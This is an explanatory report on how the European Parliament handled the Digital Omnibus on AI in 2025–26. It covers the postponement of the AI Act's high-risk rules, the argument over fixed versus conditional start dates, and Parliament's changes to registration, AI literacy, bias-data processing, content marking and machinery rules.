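# European Parliament scrutiny of the Digital Omnibus on AI, 2025–26

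## What the Commission proposed and how Parliament handles such a proposal

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a set of amendments to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In Brussels, an omnibus is a bill that changes many existing provisions at once in the name of simplification. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed this one on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. A companion bill dealt with data and privacy law. The European Parliament settled its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 and approved the final text on 16 June, after rewriting several parts of the Commission's proposal.

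### High-risk systems and their original dates

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices and leaves most other systems largely unregulated, apart from some transparency duties such as marking AI-generated images. High-risk systems fall between these two groups. A provider, the company that develops such a system or puts its name on it, may sell it in the EU only after checking that it meets requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, also have duties. The Commission's impact assessment for the Act estimated that no more than 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

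The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, such as those on machinery, medical devices and toys. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the laws already require an outside safety check of the product.

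Under the original AI Act, the rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027, according to *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

### Why the Commission wanted more time

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argues for delay because companies did not yet have things they needed, most importantly harmonised standards. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into specifications an engineer can follow. A company that follows them is presumed to comply, and in some cases may assess its own system instead of paying an outside body.

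The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 to match the final text of the Act. The two organisations missed the deadline of 31 August 2025.

Many national governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The same authorities approve the conformity assessment bodies, the outside organisations that must assess certain systems before they can be sold. Without an approved body at home, a company has to wait or find one in another country. The Commission was also still preparing a dozen sets of guidelines when it made the proposal, including the one on how to tell whether a system is high-risk.

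### The conditional start date

The Commission did not simply propose a later date. It proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to its own confirmation that companies had enough support to comply. The mechanism would have worked like this:

1. The Commission adopts a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" are available.
2. Six months after that decision, the rules begin to apply to Annex III systems.
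3. Twelve months after it, they begin to apply to Annex I systems.
4. Whatever the Commission decides or fails to decide, the rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

So each start date is the confirmation date plus the waiting period, or the final deadline, whichever comes first. The confirmation dates below are invented.

| Commission confirms on | Annex III rules start | Annex I rules start |
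|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (final deadline) | 1 July 2028 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 (final deadline) | 2 August 2028 (final deadline) |

In the middle row, six months from confirmation would run to January 2028, which is past the final deadline for Annex III, so that deadline applies instead. The confirmation still brings the Annex I date forward by a month. A confirmation on or after 2 August 2027 would have changed neither date. The longest possible delay from the original dates was 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems.

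The proposal left the meaning of "adequate" rather open. The European Commission wrote in the recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law) that the support measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. It could apparently have begun the notice period on the basis of guidelines alone. The proposal also set no deadline for the Commission's decision. A company making plans in early 2026 would therefore have known the latest date on which the rules could apply to it, but not the earliest, and might have had only six months' notice. Parliament and the Council both later preferred fixed dates.

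A later start date also increases the number of systems that the rules may never cover. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The Commission proposed to clarify that this exemption applies to a type and model, so a provider that had lawfully sold one unit before the start date could go on selling identical units without new obligations. Systems meant for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

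### The other changes

The rest of the proposal was a mixed bag:

- Companies that build or use AI would no longer have a duty to ensure that their staff understand it well enough ("AI literacy"); the Commission and national governments would instead have to encourage them to see to it.
- Small mid-caps, firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, would get the simpler paperwork and lower ceilings on fines that smaller firms already have.
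- All small and medium-sized firms could use the simplified quality management that the Act reserves for microenterprises.
- A provider that judges its own Annex III system not to be high-risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task, would no longer have to register it in an EU database, though it would still have to document its reasoning and show it to authorities on request.
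- Providers and deployers of any AI system or model could, under safeguards, process sensitive personal data such as health data to find and correct bias, which the Act had allowed only to providers of high-risk systems.
- The AI Office, a department of the Commission, would alone supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.
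- Providers of generative AI already on the market before 2 August 2026 would have until 2 February 2027 to mark its output as artificial in a machine-readable way.
- The Commission would publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, in place of a binding template.
- Providers could test Annex I systems in real-world conditions, and the AI Office could run an EU-level "regulatory sandbox", a supervised testing scheme, from 2028.
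- Conformity assessment bodies could apply once for approval under both the AI Act and the product-safety laws.
- The Commission would lose its power to give codes of practice general validity across the EU.
- Bodies that protect fundamental rights would request a company's documentation through the market surveillance authority.
- Small amendments to civil aviation law would make it easier to build the high-risk requirements into aviation rules.

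The proposal contained no ban on nudifiers, which became one of the best-known parts of the final law.

### The savings estimate

The Commission estimated that the changes would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. Its working document breaks the sum down as follows.

| Change | Saving per year | How the Commission got there |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the AI literacy duty | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies × €1,000 |
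| Delaying the high-risk rules | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million |
| Extending privileges to small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies × €2,000 |
| Ending registration of exempted systems | €148,500 | 1,485 companies × €100 |

The Commission added €3.7 million in savings for public authorities, reasoning that central supervision needs fewer staff than 27 national teams. This brought its estimate of total savings to between €297.2 million and €433.2 million.

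AI literacy accounts for just over half of the estimated business savings at the top of the range and about three-quarters at the bottom, although the main purpose of the proposal was the delay. The number of companies comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and represents the 13.5% of the 1.65 million firms with ten or more employees that use AI. The saving of €1,000 per company is a guess. The Commission had surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early, and got 44 responses. About 36% of those answering the question put their extra literacy costs at up to €10,000 a year. Since large firms were overrepresented and many companies train their staff anyway, the Commission lowered the average to "up to" €1,000, without showing how it chose that figure. Halving it would remove more than €110 million of the savings.

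The estimated saving from the delay is based on the same small survey. The Commission took its earlier estimate of the cost of the high-risk rules (€100–500 million a year, plus €100 million for verification) and asked companies how much more they would pay if they had to comply without standards. A fifth expected an increase of over 80%, 13% an increase of 50–80%, and 27% an increase of 20–50%; the rest gave no figure. The Commission's average of 34% can be reproduced by using 80% for the top group and the midpoints for the other two, and counting everyone who gave no figure as zero. That probably makes the estimate too low, given the survey answers. However, the Commission listed the saving as recurring, although it is temporary because the extra cost disappears once the standards exist.

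Dropping the registration duty would have saved each affected company about €100, and it was among the changes that civil society groups fought hardest.

The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment for these changes. It called its amendments "technical in nature" and saw no policy options worth comparing. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, points out that the EU institutions have agreed that proposals in the Commission's work programme should generally come with an impact assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, a think-tank analysis of the wider package, calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided. That criticism seems fair for the AI part, because the working document concedes that delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights but does not put a monetary value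 on this.

### How the bill moved through Parliament

The proposal followed the ordinary legislative procedure, under which Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text for it to become law. The Council is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments.

Parliament does most of its work on a proposal in committee. Two committees shared responsibility for this file: IMCO, which covers the internal market and consumer protection, and LIBE, which covers civil liberties, justice and home affairs. They produced one report and voted on it together. Each appointed a rapporteur, the member who drafts the report and later negotiates for Parliament. The other political groups named shadow rapporteurs to follow the file and negotiate amendments.

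Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported the two appointments on 19 January. IMCO chose Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party who had been a shadow rapporteur on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. She promised to tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules". LIBE chose Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe and co-chair of Parliament's working group on implementing the AI Act.

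Members of the European Parliament sit in political groups rather than national delegations. Roughly from left to right, these are:

- The Left
- the Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA)
- the Socialists and Democrats (S&D)
- Renew Europe, the liberals
- the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right and the largest group
- the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR)
- Patriots for Europe (PfE)
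- Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN)

A few members belong to no group. The EPP and Renew together hold well under half the seats, so the two rapporteurs needed votes from outside those groups.

After the committees adopt their report, the plenary (all members together) votes on it, but that first vote does not make law. In March 2026 the plenary adopted its amendments and sent the file back to the committees so that negotiations could begin. The Council had adopted its own position on 13 March. Negotiators from both sides then met the Commission in trilogue, the closed talks in which most EU laws take their final shape, and Niestadt dates their agreement to 7 May. The committees approved the deal on 2 June and the plenary on 16 June. The Council then still had to adopt it formally before it could be published in the EU's Official Journal. All of this took place within the first of three possible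 readings, as there was no time for the other two.

### The deadline of 2 August 2026

Time was short because the AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III systems would start on 2 August 2026 unless a new law in force by then changed that. The Commission had made its proposal only eight and a half months before that date. To save time, it proposed that the amendments take effect on the third day after publication, rather than the twentieth, which is the default for EU laws. Even so, the law had to be published by 29 July to be in force before 2 August.

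If the negotiations had overrun, the original Act would have applied as written. Providers would have had to meet the full requirements for every new Annex III system, and for every older one whose design they significantly changed, even though there were no harmonised standards and some countries had no authority in place. Generative AI already on the market would have needed machine-readable marking from the same day. The Annex I rules for AI in products were less urgent because they were not due to apply until August 2027.

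## The argument over postponing the high-risk rules

Three of Parliament's political groups objected to the Digital Omnibus on AI before the Commission published it. After a draft leaked, the S&D, the Greens/EFA and Renew sent the Commission separate letters on 11 and 12 November 2025. In S&D's *Safeguarding Europe's Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025), six MEPs, including Brando Benifei, a rapporteur on the original AI Act, opposed any delay, known in Brussels as "stop the clock". In Greens/EFA's *Safeguard strong rules for European tech sovereignty* (2025), ten MEPs, including IMCO's chair, Anna Cavazzini, also argued against a pause.

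Renew Europe's criticism was milder. In its *Digital Package* (2025), five MEPs asked the Commission to withdraw several changes to data-protection law. They also worried that the AI Act would no longer require registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, but they did not object to delaying the high-risk rules. One of the five, Michael McNamara, became LIBE's rapporteur two months later.

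When the proposal came out on 19 November, the EPP welcomed it and hoped for quick adoption, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. The S&D, the Greens and The Left were already planning to reject it, and Renew was divided. Agence Europe thought the right might pass the bill with the far right's support.

MEPs then discussed the proposal in public four times by the end of January: in plenary on 25 November, in IMCO and the industry committee (ITRE) on 3 December, and in LIBE on 26 January 2026. These sessions also covered the data and privacy bill, which often got more attention. Ermert reported in *Digital "Omnibus"* that Green and S&D members at the LIBE hearing warned mainly about a new definition of personal data.

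### Whether companies could comply in time

On 11 November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the main reason for a delay, which was that technical standards were not ready. Euronews (2025) quoted her as saying they "need to be ready one year before the next phase". Two weeks later she told the plenary that the Commission was not backing down from the AI Act, and only wanted companies to have standards and guidance to work with before the high-risk rules began. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2025) lists that debate as "Digital Package", and Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party, republishes the speeches.

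The shortage of standards was largely undisputed. On 3 December Benifei, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the AI Act with McNamara, told IMCO that the AI Office had named missing standards to the group as a key problem, along with overlaps between EU laws and a lack of resources at national authorities (Advertising Information Group, *AIG Newsletter 8 December 2025*, 2025). Some governments also wanted more time. Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI, backed the postponement at a summit in Berlin and complained that the Act "now comes with too many uncertainties" (Euronews, 2025).

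Renate Nikolay, deputy head of the Commission's digital department, made the case for postponement at greater length to LIBE in January. She had helped negotiate the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and said its record showed what fragmented application does to businesses. With the AI Act's standards missing, she said, the EU could either "simply run into this without legal certainty" or deal with the problem first (Andrews, *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*).

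The EPP agreed, though its members talked more about the untidiness of EU digital law than about standards. Andreas Schwab, a German member, told the plenary that the founders of a Black Forest start-up he had just visited were clever and understood data protection perfectly well, but needed coherent rules. He did not mention the start date in the speeches that Partei des Fortschritts reproduces. But Arba Kokalari, IMCO's rapporteur, said in the EPP Group's Dutch-language press release *Het voor EU-bedrijven gemakkelijker maken om AI te ontwikkelen en te gebruiken* that the group wanted to give companies more time.

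Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the claim that companies cannot comply without them is wrong if taken literally. A provider can work out for itself how to meet the Act's requirements, though this would cost more and leave it less sure that it had complied. The Commission's own savings estimate likewise treated the problem as an extra cost. The claim holds better for systems that need an outside assessment, because a provider could meet every requirement and still be unable to sell its system if no approved body had the capacity to assess it.

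Opponents of the delay wanted the standards finished instead. The S&D wanted the Commission to concentrate on that and on guidance explaining how the AI Act fits with other laws. The 127 organisations that protested in November likewise asked for more guidance and tools for companies and authorities. This advice was sensible but late, because the standards bodies had already missed their deadline. Nobody in these debates explained how they could finish early enough for companies to use the standards before August 2026.

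The Greens/EFA argued that a pause justified by late standards removes the reason to finish them quickly and rewards those who had tried to slow the work down. They gave no names or examples. But the reasoning is sound if the start date depends on the standards, because a company with experts on the drafting committees could put off its own obligations by dragging out the drafting. The final deadline in the Commission's proposal limited this, as did the Commission's freedom to start the countdown to the rules taking effect without the standards.

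### Who bears the risk during a delay

Civil-society groups had opposed a postponement since the summer. In July, EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, published the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), in which academics, experts and organisations opposed "any attempt to delay or re-open" the Act. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2025) wrote to the Commission on 12 November asking it to uphold the Act.

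The largest protest came a day later, according to the date on ENAR's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025). In a joint statement, 127 civil-society organisations and trade unions, later 133, called the plans potentially "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Amnesty International's *Joint statement* gives the full text. Most of it concerns privacy, and only half a sentence deals with timing, complaining that the Commission would delay "penalties for selling dangerous AI systems".

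That complaint raises the question of who bears the burden of the missing standards. Starting the rules on time would mean extra compliance costs and perhaps delayed products for companies, while starting them late would shift the risk to the people the systems are used to judge. A job applicant rejected by a ranking program in early 2027 would not be protected by the provider's duty to check the program's training data or the employer's duty to have someone competent oversee it. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply, as would the AI Act's outright bans. But these laws mostly help people after something has gone wrong and they have noticed it, while the high-risk rules are meant to catch faults before the product goes on sale.

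Part of that risk would remain after the delay, because systems already on the market when the rules begin would be exempt. Neither Virkkunen on 25 November nor Nikolay, in the published accounts of the January hearing, said what would protect people during the delay.

EDRi also argued in *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* that the changes would punish firms that want legal certainty and mean to follow the rules. If the rules were delayed, a provider that had spent money preparing for August 2026 would have to compete for longer with providers that had not.

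On 16 December, after the proposal came out, BEUC urged national governments to oppose further deregulation and named the "stop the clock" among its concerns, according to Agence Europe's *BEUC urges Member States not to back European Commission's digital simplification package*.

### A start date that could move

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, had signed his group's letter against a pause, but he took a softer line in the plenary on 25 November. According to the record that Partei des Fortschritts reproduces, he told Virkkunen that a pause for high-risk systems was "understandable", but he objected to the conditional start date because "ending it at any moment makes planning impossible".

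Companies would have had at least six months' notice, so the rules could not have started "at any moment", but the uncertainty was considerable. If the amendments had taken effect at the end of July 2026 and the Commission had confirmed at once, the Annex III rules would have started at the end of January 2027. If it had never confirmed, they would have started on 2 December 2027. A company planning in the spring of 2026 therefore faced a range of about ten months, within which the Commission would decide the start date. The six-month minimum was also only half the time that Virkkunen herself had said companies needed with the standards.

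In her closing speech that evening, she discussed competitiveness and the Commission's plans for further simplification but did not respond to Lagodinsky's point. At IMCO on 3 December, the Commission said only that it wanted to align the AI Act's deadlines with the available standards.

Industry mostly wanted a delay. Paul, Weiss' *An Uncertain Journey on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's note to clients, mentions "widespread calls from industry to stop the clock". But business groups disagreed about how to set the new date:

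- CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, wanted fixed dates.
- SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted the start of the rules linked to the standards.
- Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms operators, wanted a full year between the publication of the standards and the start of the rules.

These requests reflect different worries. A fixed date suits a large company with a compliance department, which can budget for it and, if necessary, manage without standards. A small firm is more likely to need a standard to know how to comply, so its worst outcome is a date that arrives before the standard. The operators' request could have led to the longest delay. With standards published on 1 June 2027, a full year would have run to June 2028, six months past the Commission's final deadline for Annex III.

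SMEunited had support from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups. The EESC's *Digital Omnibus* recommended tying the deadlines to both the standards and the capacity of the bodies that assess high-risk systems. A link to standards alone would have been more predictable than the Commission's proposal, because anyone can see whether a standard exists, whereas the proposal would have let the Commission decide for itself what counted as adequate support.

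Every version of the delay also depended on changing the law before 2 August 2026. By early December, advisers and people in industry were warning of "regulatory chaos", according to a Politico report summarised by the Advertising Information Group. They feared that the original rules might apply briefly before the new ones replaced them.

### The missing impact assessment

An impact assessment compares several ways of solving a problem and estimates who would gain and lose from each. Under the Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making, which Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed in 2016, the Commission prepares one for proposals likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. Proposals in its work programme need one only "as a general rule", which left room for exceptions. The Commission did not prepare one for the Digital Omnibus on AI because it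 considered its amendments technical and saw no options to compare.

Some who did not oppose the delay still criticised how the Commission had prepared the proposal. In its letter, Renew Europe asked for evidence, proper consultation and an impact assessment, "in particular when it comes to fundamental rights". The S&D wrote that amending the Act before it was fully in force, and without a factual assessment, broke the Commission's own commitments on better regulation. Lagodinsky complained in plenary that the package reopened recent laws "without impact assessment, without evidence". The Commission replied at IMCO that the reforms were based on EU assessments and would improve clarity and competitiveness.

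"Technical" fairly describes some of the amendments, such as letting an assessment body apply once for approval under two laws, but not the delay, which accounts for nearly half of the business savings at the top of the Commission's own range. The Commission could also have compared this delay with alternatives, such as a fixed later date, a shorter delay, or a delay only for requirements that had no standard yet.

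Urgency would have been a better defence of the decision to skip a full assessment. An assessment takes months, and waiting for one would probably have made the proposal too late to change the law before August 2026. However, the Commission had known for some time that the standards were running late.

Shortly before the trilogue began in 2026, forty organisations, including Amnesty and EDRi, called on the EU institutions to reject the bill on both procedural and substantive grounds. They objected in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately.

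### The charge of American influence

In their November letter, the Greens/EFA had described the Commission as "pressured by big-tech and U.S. lobbying" and by some member states. Stieffatre reported in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan* that Leïla Chaibi, a French member of The Left, planned a written question on the role of US technology lobbies, with about thirty co-signatories from The Left, the Greens and the S&D. The 127 signatories of the joint statement, including Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying in Brussels, accused the EU of "giving in to powerful corporate and state actors".

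McNamara, by then one of the two MEPs in charge of the bill, made the same charge at the LIBE hearing on 26 January. According to Ermert, he found it astonishing that the Commission's drafts "reproduce proposals from the major Big Tech companies article by article". He also wondered whether those companies' demands explained some governments' requests for a delay better than the difficulty of finding staff and money for enforcement did. He asked whether this would set a precedent that an EU law stands only until a powerful lobby or a foreign government questions it. McNamara had signed a letter that did not contest the delay, so his objection was more to how the proposal had come about than to postponement itself.

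Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Social Democrat, said the AI Act had taken years to negotiate and was not yet fully in force, so "there has to be a record" of the thinking that led the Commission to reopen it. He suggested that the Commission publish its communications to show that the idea had come from inside the institution.

Nikolay answered that the changes followed months of consultation and that the Commission had listened to European businesses' concerns. She also cited Mario Draghi's report on EU competitiveness. Virkkunen had made a similar case to the plenary in November, saying that very large global companies can cope with administrative burdens but smaller ones cannot, so the package was "for Europe". These are plausible motives, but neither Nikolay nor Virkkunen offered the kind of record López Aguilar wanted. Andrews reports that Nikolay answered him by returning to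 the GDPR and the missing standards.

Even an article-by-article match between a company's wishes and a bill's text does not show that one caused the other. European firms, the EESC and the French government had their own reasons for wanting more time, and the standards were late. The conditional start date fits the charge particularly poorly, because CCIA Europe, the lobby group closest to the large American companies, wanted fixed dates. McNamara's suspicion may well be right about other parts of the package, and it is hard to rule out for the delay without the Commission's records, but the delay is the part most easily explained without it.

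### Parliament accepts the delay and fixes the dates

In the position it adopted on 26 March 2026, Parliament agreed to postpone the high-risk rules and removed the Commission's power to decide when they would start. Annex III systems would have to comply from 2 December 2027 and Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. MEPs wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026). The Council had already chosen fixed dates, and the final law also sets fixed dates.

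A fixed date answered Lagodinsky's concern, because companies could plan around it and no Commission decision could bring it forward. It also dealt with much of the Greens' worry about incentives. Since the date no longer depended on the standards, drafting them slowly would not delay the rules and would leave companies less time to prepare.

Parliament made the Commission's final deadlines the only dates, which lengthens the delay in some cases because the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards arrive early. BEUC, EDRi and Amnesty had wanted no delay at all, so for them this was in one respect worse than the Commission's proposal. After Parliament's vote, the forty organisations wrote that the bill left people without "adequate and timely protection" from high-risk systems, and gave biometric identification and AI in schools as examples.

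Among the business groups, CCIA Europe got the method it had asked for. Connect Europe and GSMA would get the full year they wanted with the standards before the rules apply only if the standards were ready by 2 December 2026 for Annex III systems and by 2 August 2027 for Annex I. SMEunited and the EESC lost the link between the start dates and the standards. If the standards are late again, then in December 2027 small firms will face the problem that the delay was meant to solve, unless the EU amends the Act again.

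## What Parliament changed besides the dates

Parliament largely accepted the delay but rewrote much of the rest of the bill. It restored two duties that the Commission wanted to end, shortened a grace period and added a ban on nudifiers. But it asked for lighter rules for AI in products than the Commission had proposed. The last column of the table follows Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law as signed on 8 July 2026.

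| Provision | Commission | Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | End the duty | Keep it | Keep it, with a shorter form |
| AI literacy | Authorities encourage companies | Companies must act | Companies must act, with no set level to reach |
| Sensitive data for bias checks | Any system, where "necessary" | Any system; "strictly" necessary only for providers of high-risk systems | Any system, where "strictly necessary" |
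| Marking by generative AI already on the market | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | AI Act still applies directly | Move all these products to their own safety laws | Move machinery only |
| Nudifiers | No ban | Ban, except with effective safeguards | Wider ban, with a redrafted exception |

### Registering systems that providers exempt themselves

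A provider can exempt its own Annex III system from the high-risk rules if, for instance, the system performs a narrow procedural task or does only preparatory work for a human assessment. No authority has to approve that decision before the product goes on sale.

A tool that converts CVs into a common layout could plausibly qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks job applicants could not, because the AI Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people. Many products fall between the two, such as one that sorts CVs by experience into folders for a recruiter to open. If the provider wrongly calls this sorting a clerical task, applicants lose all the protections of the high-risk rules and are unlikely to find out.

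The original Act made the provider register the system. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement. Without it, an authority could still have asked for the provider's written assessment, but only after learning that the system existed.

In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, recommended keeping the registration duty. They argued that ending it would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption too freely. Civil-society groups defended the duty in a letter in February, and Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, also objected to its removal. Renew had raised the same worry before the proposal was published.

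The negotiators' comparison table of 8 May 2026 shows that Parliament deleted the Commission's amendment on registration. The negotiators agreed to leave it out, and the recitals of the final law describe registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

The registration form still got shorter. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt, or list the countries where it is available. They must still state the system's purpose and which of the exemption's conditions they rely on. A journalist looking up the CV sorter could see that its maker calls it a narrow procedural tool, but not why. Only an authority can demand the full assessment. This is a loss for public scrutiny, and the saving must be tiny, since the Commission valued the whole registration duty at about €100 per company.

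### Training staff to understand AI

Since February 2025 the AI Act had required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The duty covers almost every organisation that uses AI at work, whether or not the system is high-risk. The Commission proposed dropping this duty and having the Commission and national governments encourage AI literacy instead. The two data-protection bodies wanted to keep the duty.

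Parliament kept a duty on AI literacy but softened it. Its amendment would require companies to take measures to help their staff improve their AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reached a specific level. Parliament's summary of its position mentions only "AI system providers", but the amendment also covered deployers, a much larger group. Parliament largely prevailed on this point over the Council, whose text had kept the Commission's approach of encouragement.

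The final wording requires measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, suited to the employees' knowledge and to the people on whom the system will be used. A hospital would presumably have to offer more to doctors who rely on a diagnostic tool than to an office worker who uses a chatbot to edit emails. Parliament also wanted official guidance on how to comply and a public AI literacy campaign. The final text includes neither, but it requires the Commission to publish practical examples.

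The recital on this article oddly repeats the Commission's case against a binding duty, including the burden on smaller firms, and then introduces one. The practical change may be modest, because the old rule did not require a guaranteed result either. It required companies to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy, whereas the new one requires them to do something useful towards it. A firm that runs a short, relevant course and keeps a record of it probably complies.

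The duty is also enforceable. National governments must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, and the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any provision that applies to them. The Commission's largest estimated saving assumed that the duty would disappear, so some of that money will now go to training.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

An employer must know which applicants are disabled before it can check whether its hiring software rejects them more often than others. EU data-protection law forbids using such information, or data on ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The AI Act created one for bias checks, but only for providers of high-risk systems and only where the processing was "strictly necessary".

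The Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers and to every kind of AI system or model, and removing the word "strictly" from its necessity test. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, objected. The data-protection bodies accepted that bias checks outside the high-risk category can be worthwhile, but wanted narrower limits and the old test of strict necessity.

All three institutions ended up supporting the extension, but they disagreed on how strict the necessity test should be. According to the comparison table, Parliament's amendment restored "strictly necessary" for providers of high-risk systems but required only "necessary" for everyone else. The amendment was therefore less strict than Parliament's summary, which describes safeguards to ensure that the processing happens only where strictly necessary. The Council used the stricter wording for both groups, and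 the final law follows the Council.

How much difference does one adverb make? Probably less than the dispute suggests, because Parliament's text, like the final one, applied the same list of conditions to everyone:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data, and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
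- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary ("strictly necessary" in the final law) and why other data would not have worked.

The first condition already rules out collecting sensitive data for convenience. The word "strictly" mainly makes it easier for a regulator or court to reject a weak justification. For systems outside the high-risk category, and for deployers, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. One example in the final law is scoring tools that public bodies use to assess permit applications.

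A small employer that bought its hiring software may be able to detect a bias but not fix it, and the ban on sharing appears to stop the employer from giving the sensitive data to the developer, who could fix it. The employer also has no obligation to look for bias.

Companies could use this permission as soon as the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, so that they could begin checking their systems before they were required to. The high-risk requirements would not apply until December 2027.

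### Marking AI-generated content

The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it, for example with a watermark or hidden data in the file. The rule covers text, images, audio and video, and was due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted to give systems already on the market by then another six months to comply, and the Council agreed, but Parliament offered three.

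They settled on four months, so the grace period ended on 2 December 2026. It covered only systems launched before 2 August, and any generator launched from that date had to mark its output from the first day. The law firm Cobalt points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Act's other transparency duties also began on 2 August. These include telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot and disclosing deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

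This was the smallest of the disputes, since the two sides were at most three months apart. The grace period only gave older image generators a later deadline, so it was less generous than the exemption for older high-risk systems, which can last indefinitely.

### AI in machines, toys and medical devices

In the dispute over Annex I of the AI Act, Parliament wanted to go further than the Commission in relieving companies. The annex has two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside each product's own safety law. This section originally listed twelve sets of product rules. It covers medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment, and used to cover machinery. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars. Instead, the EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into the laws for those products.

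Manufacturers complained that they had to comply with two laws at once. The Commission's proposal eased some procedures but left the products subject to both laws. In a joint letter of 12 March 2026, industry groups pressed for more relief. European doctors warned against loosening the rules for medical AI.

Parliament sided mostly with industry. Its position would have moved everything in Section A to Section B. According to the recital it proposed, overlapping rules could raise costs "without providing additional benefits" for health, safety or fundamental rights. Parliament would have kept the AI requirements by treating them as essential safety requirements under the product laws, and the Commission could have adapted them to each sector. But twelve sectors would then have had their own versions of rules that the AI Act was meant to make uniform.

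The Council wanted to keep Section A and have the Commission explain how companies could combine their paperwork. The compromise moves only machinery out of Section A. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must have requirements in force under the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight and incident reporting, and that give a consistent level of protection. The European Parliament's summary of the final text correctly says that machinery need "only" comply with sectoral safety rules, but those rules are supposed to contain much the same AI requirements.

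The exemption is therefore narrower than it sounds, and its safety depends on the Commission finishing the new rules on time. The AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, so if the new rules are late, a machine with high-risk AI could go on sale in August 2028 without meeting either set. There is reason to worry about delay, because late standards prompted the omnibus in the first place.

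Medical devices and the other products stay in Section A, so the doctors avoided the change in Parliament's text. Manufacturers may still get some relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because a product law already protects people at least as well, without lowering the overall level of protection. The only reason the final law gives for treating machinery differently is "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", which could apply to any sector.

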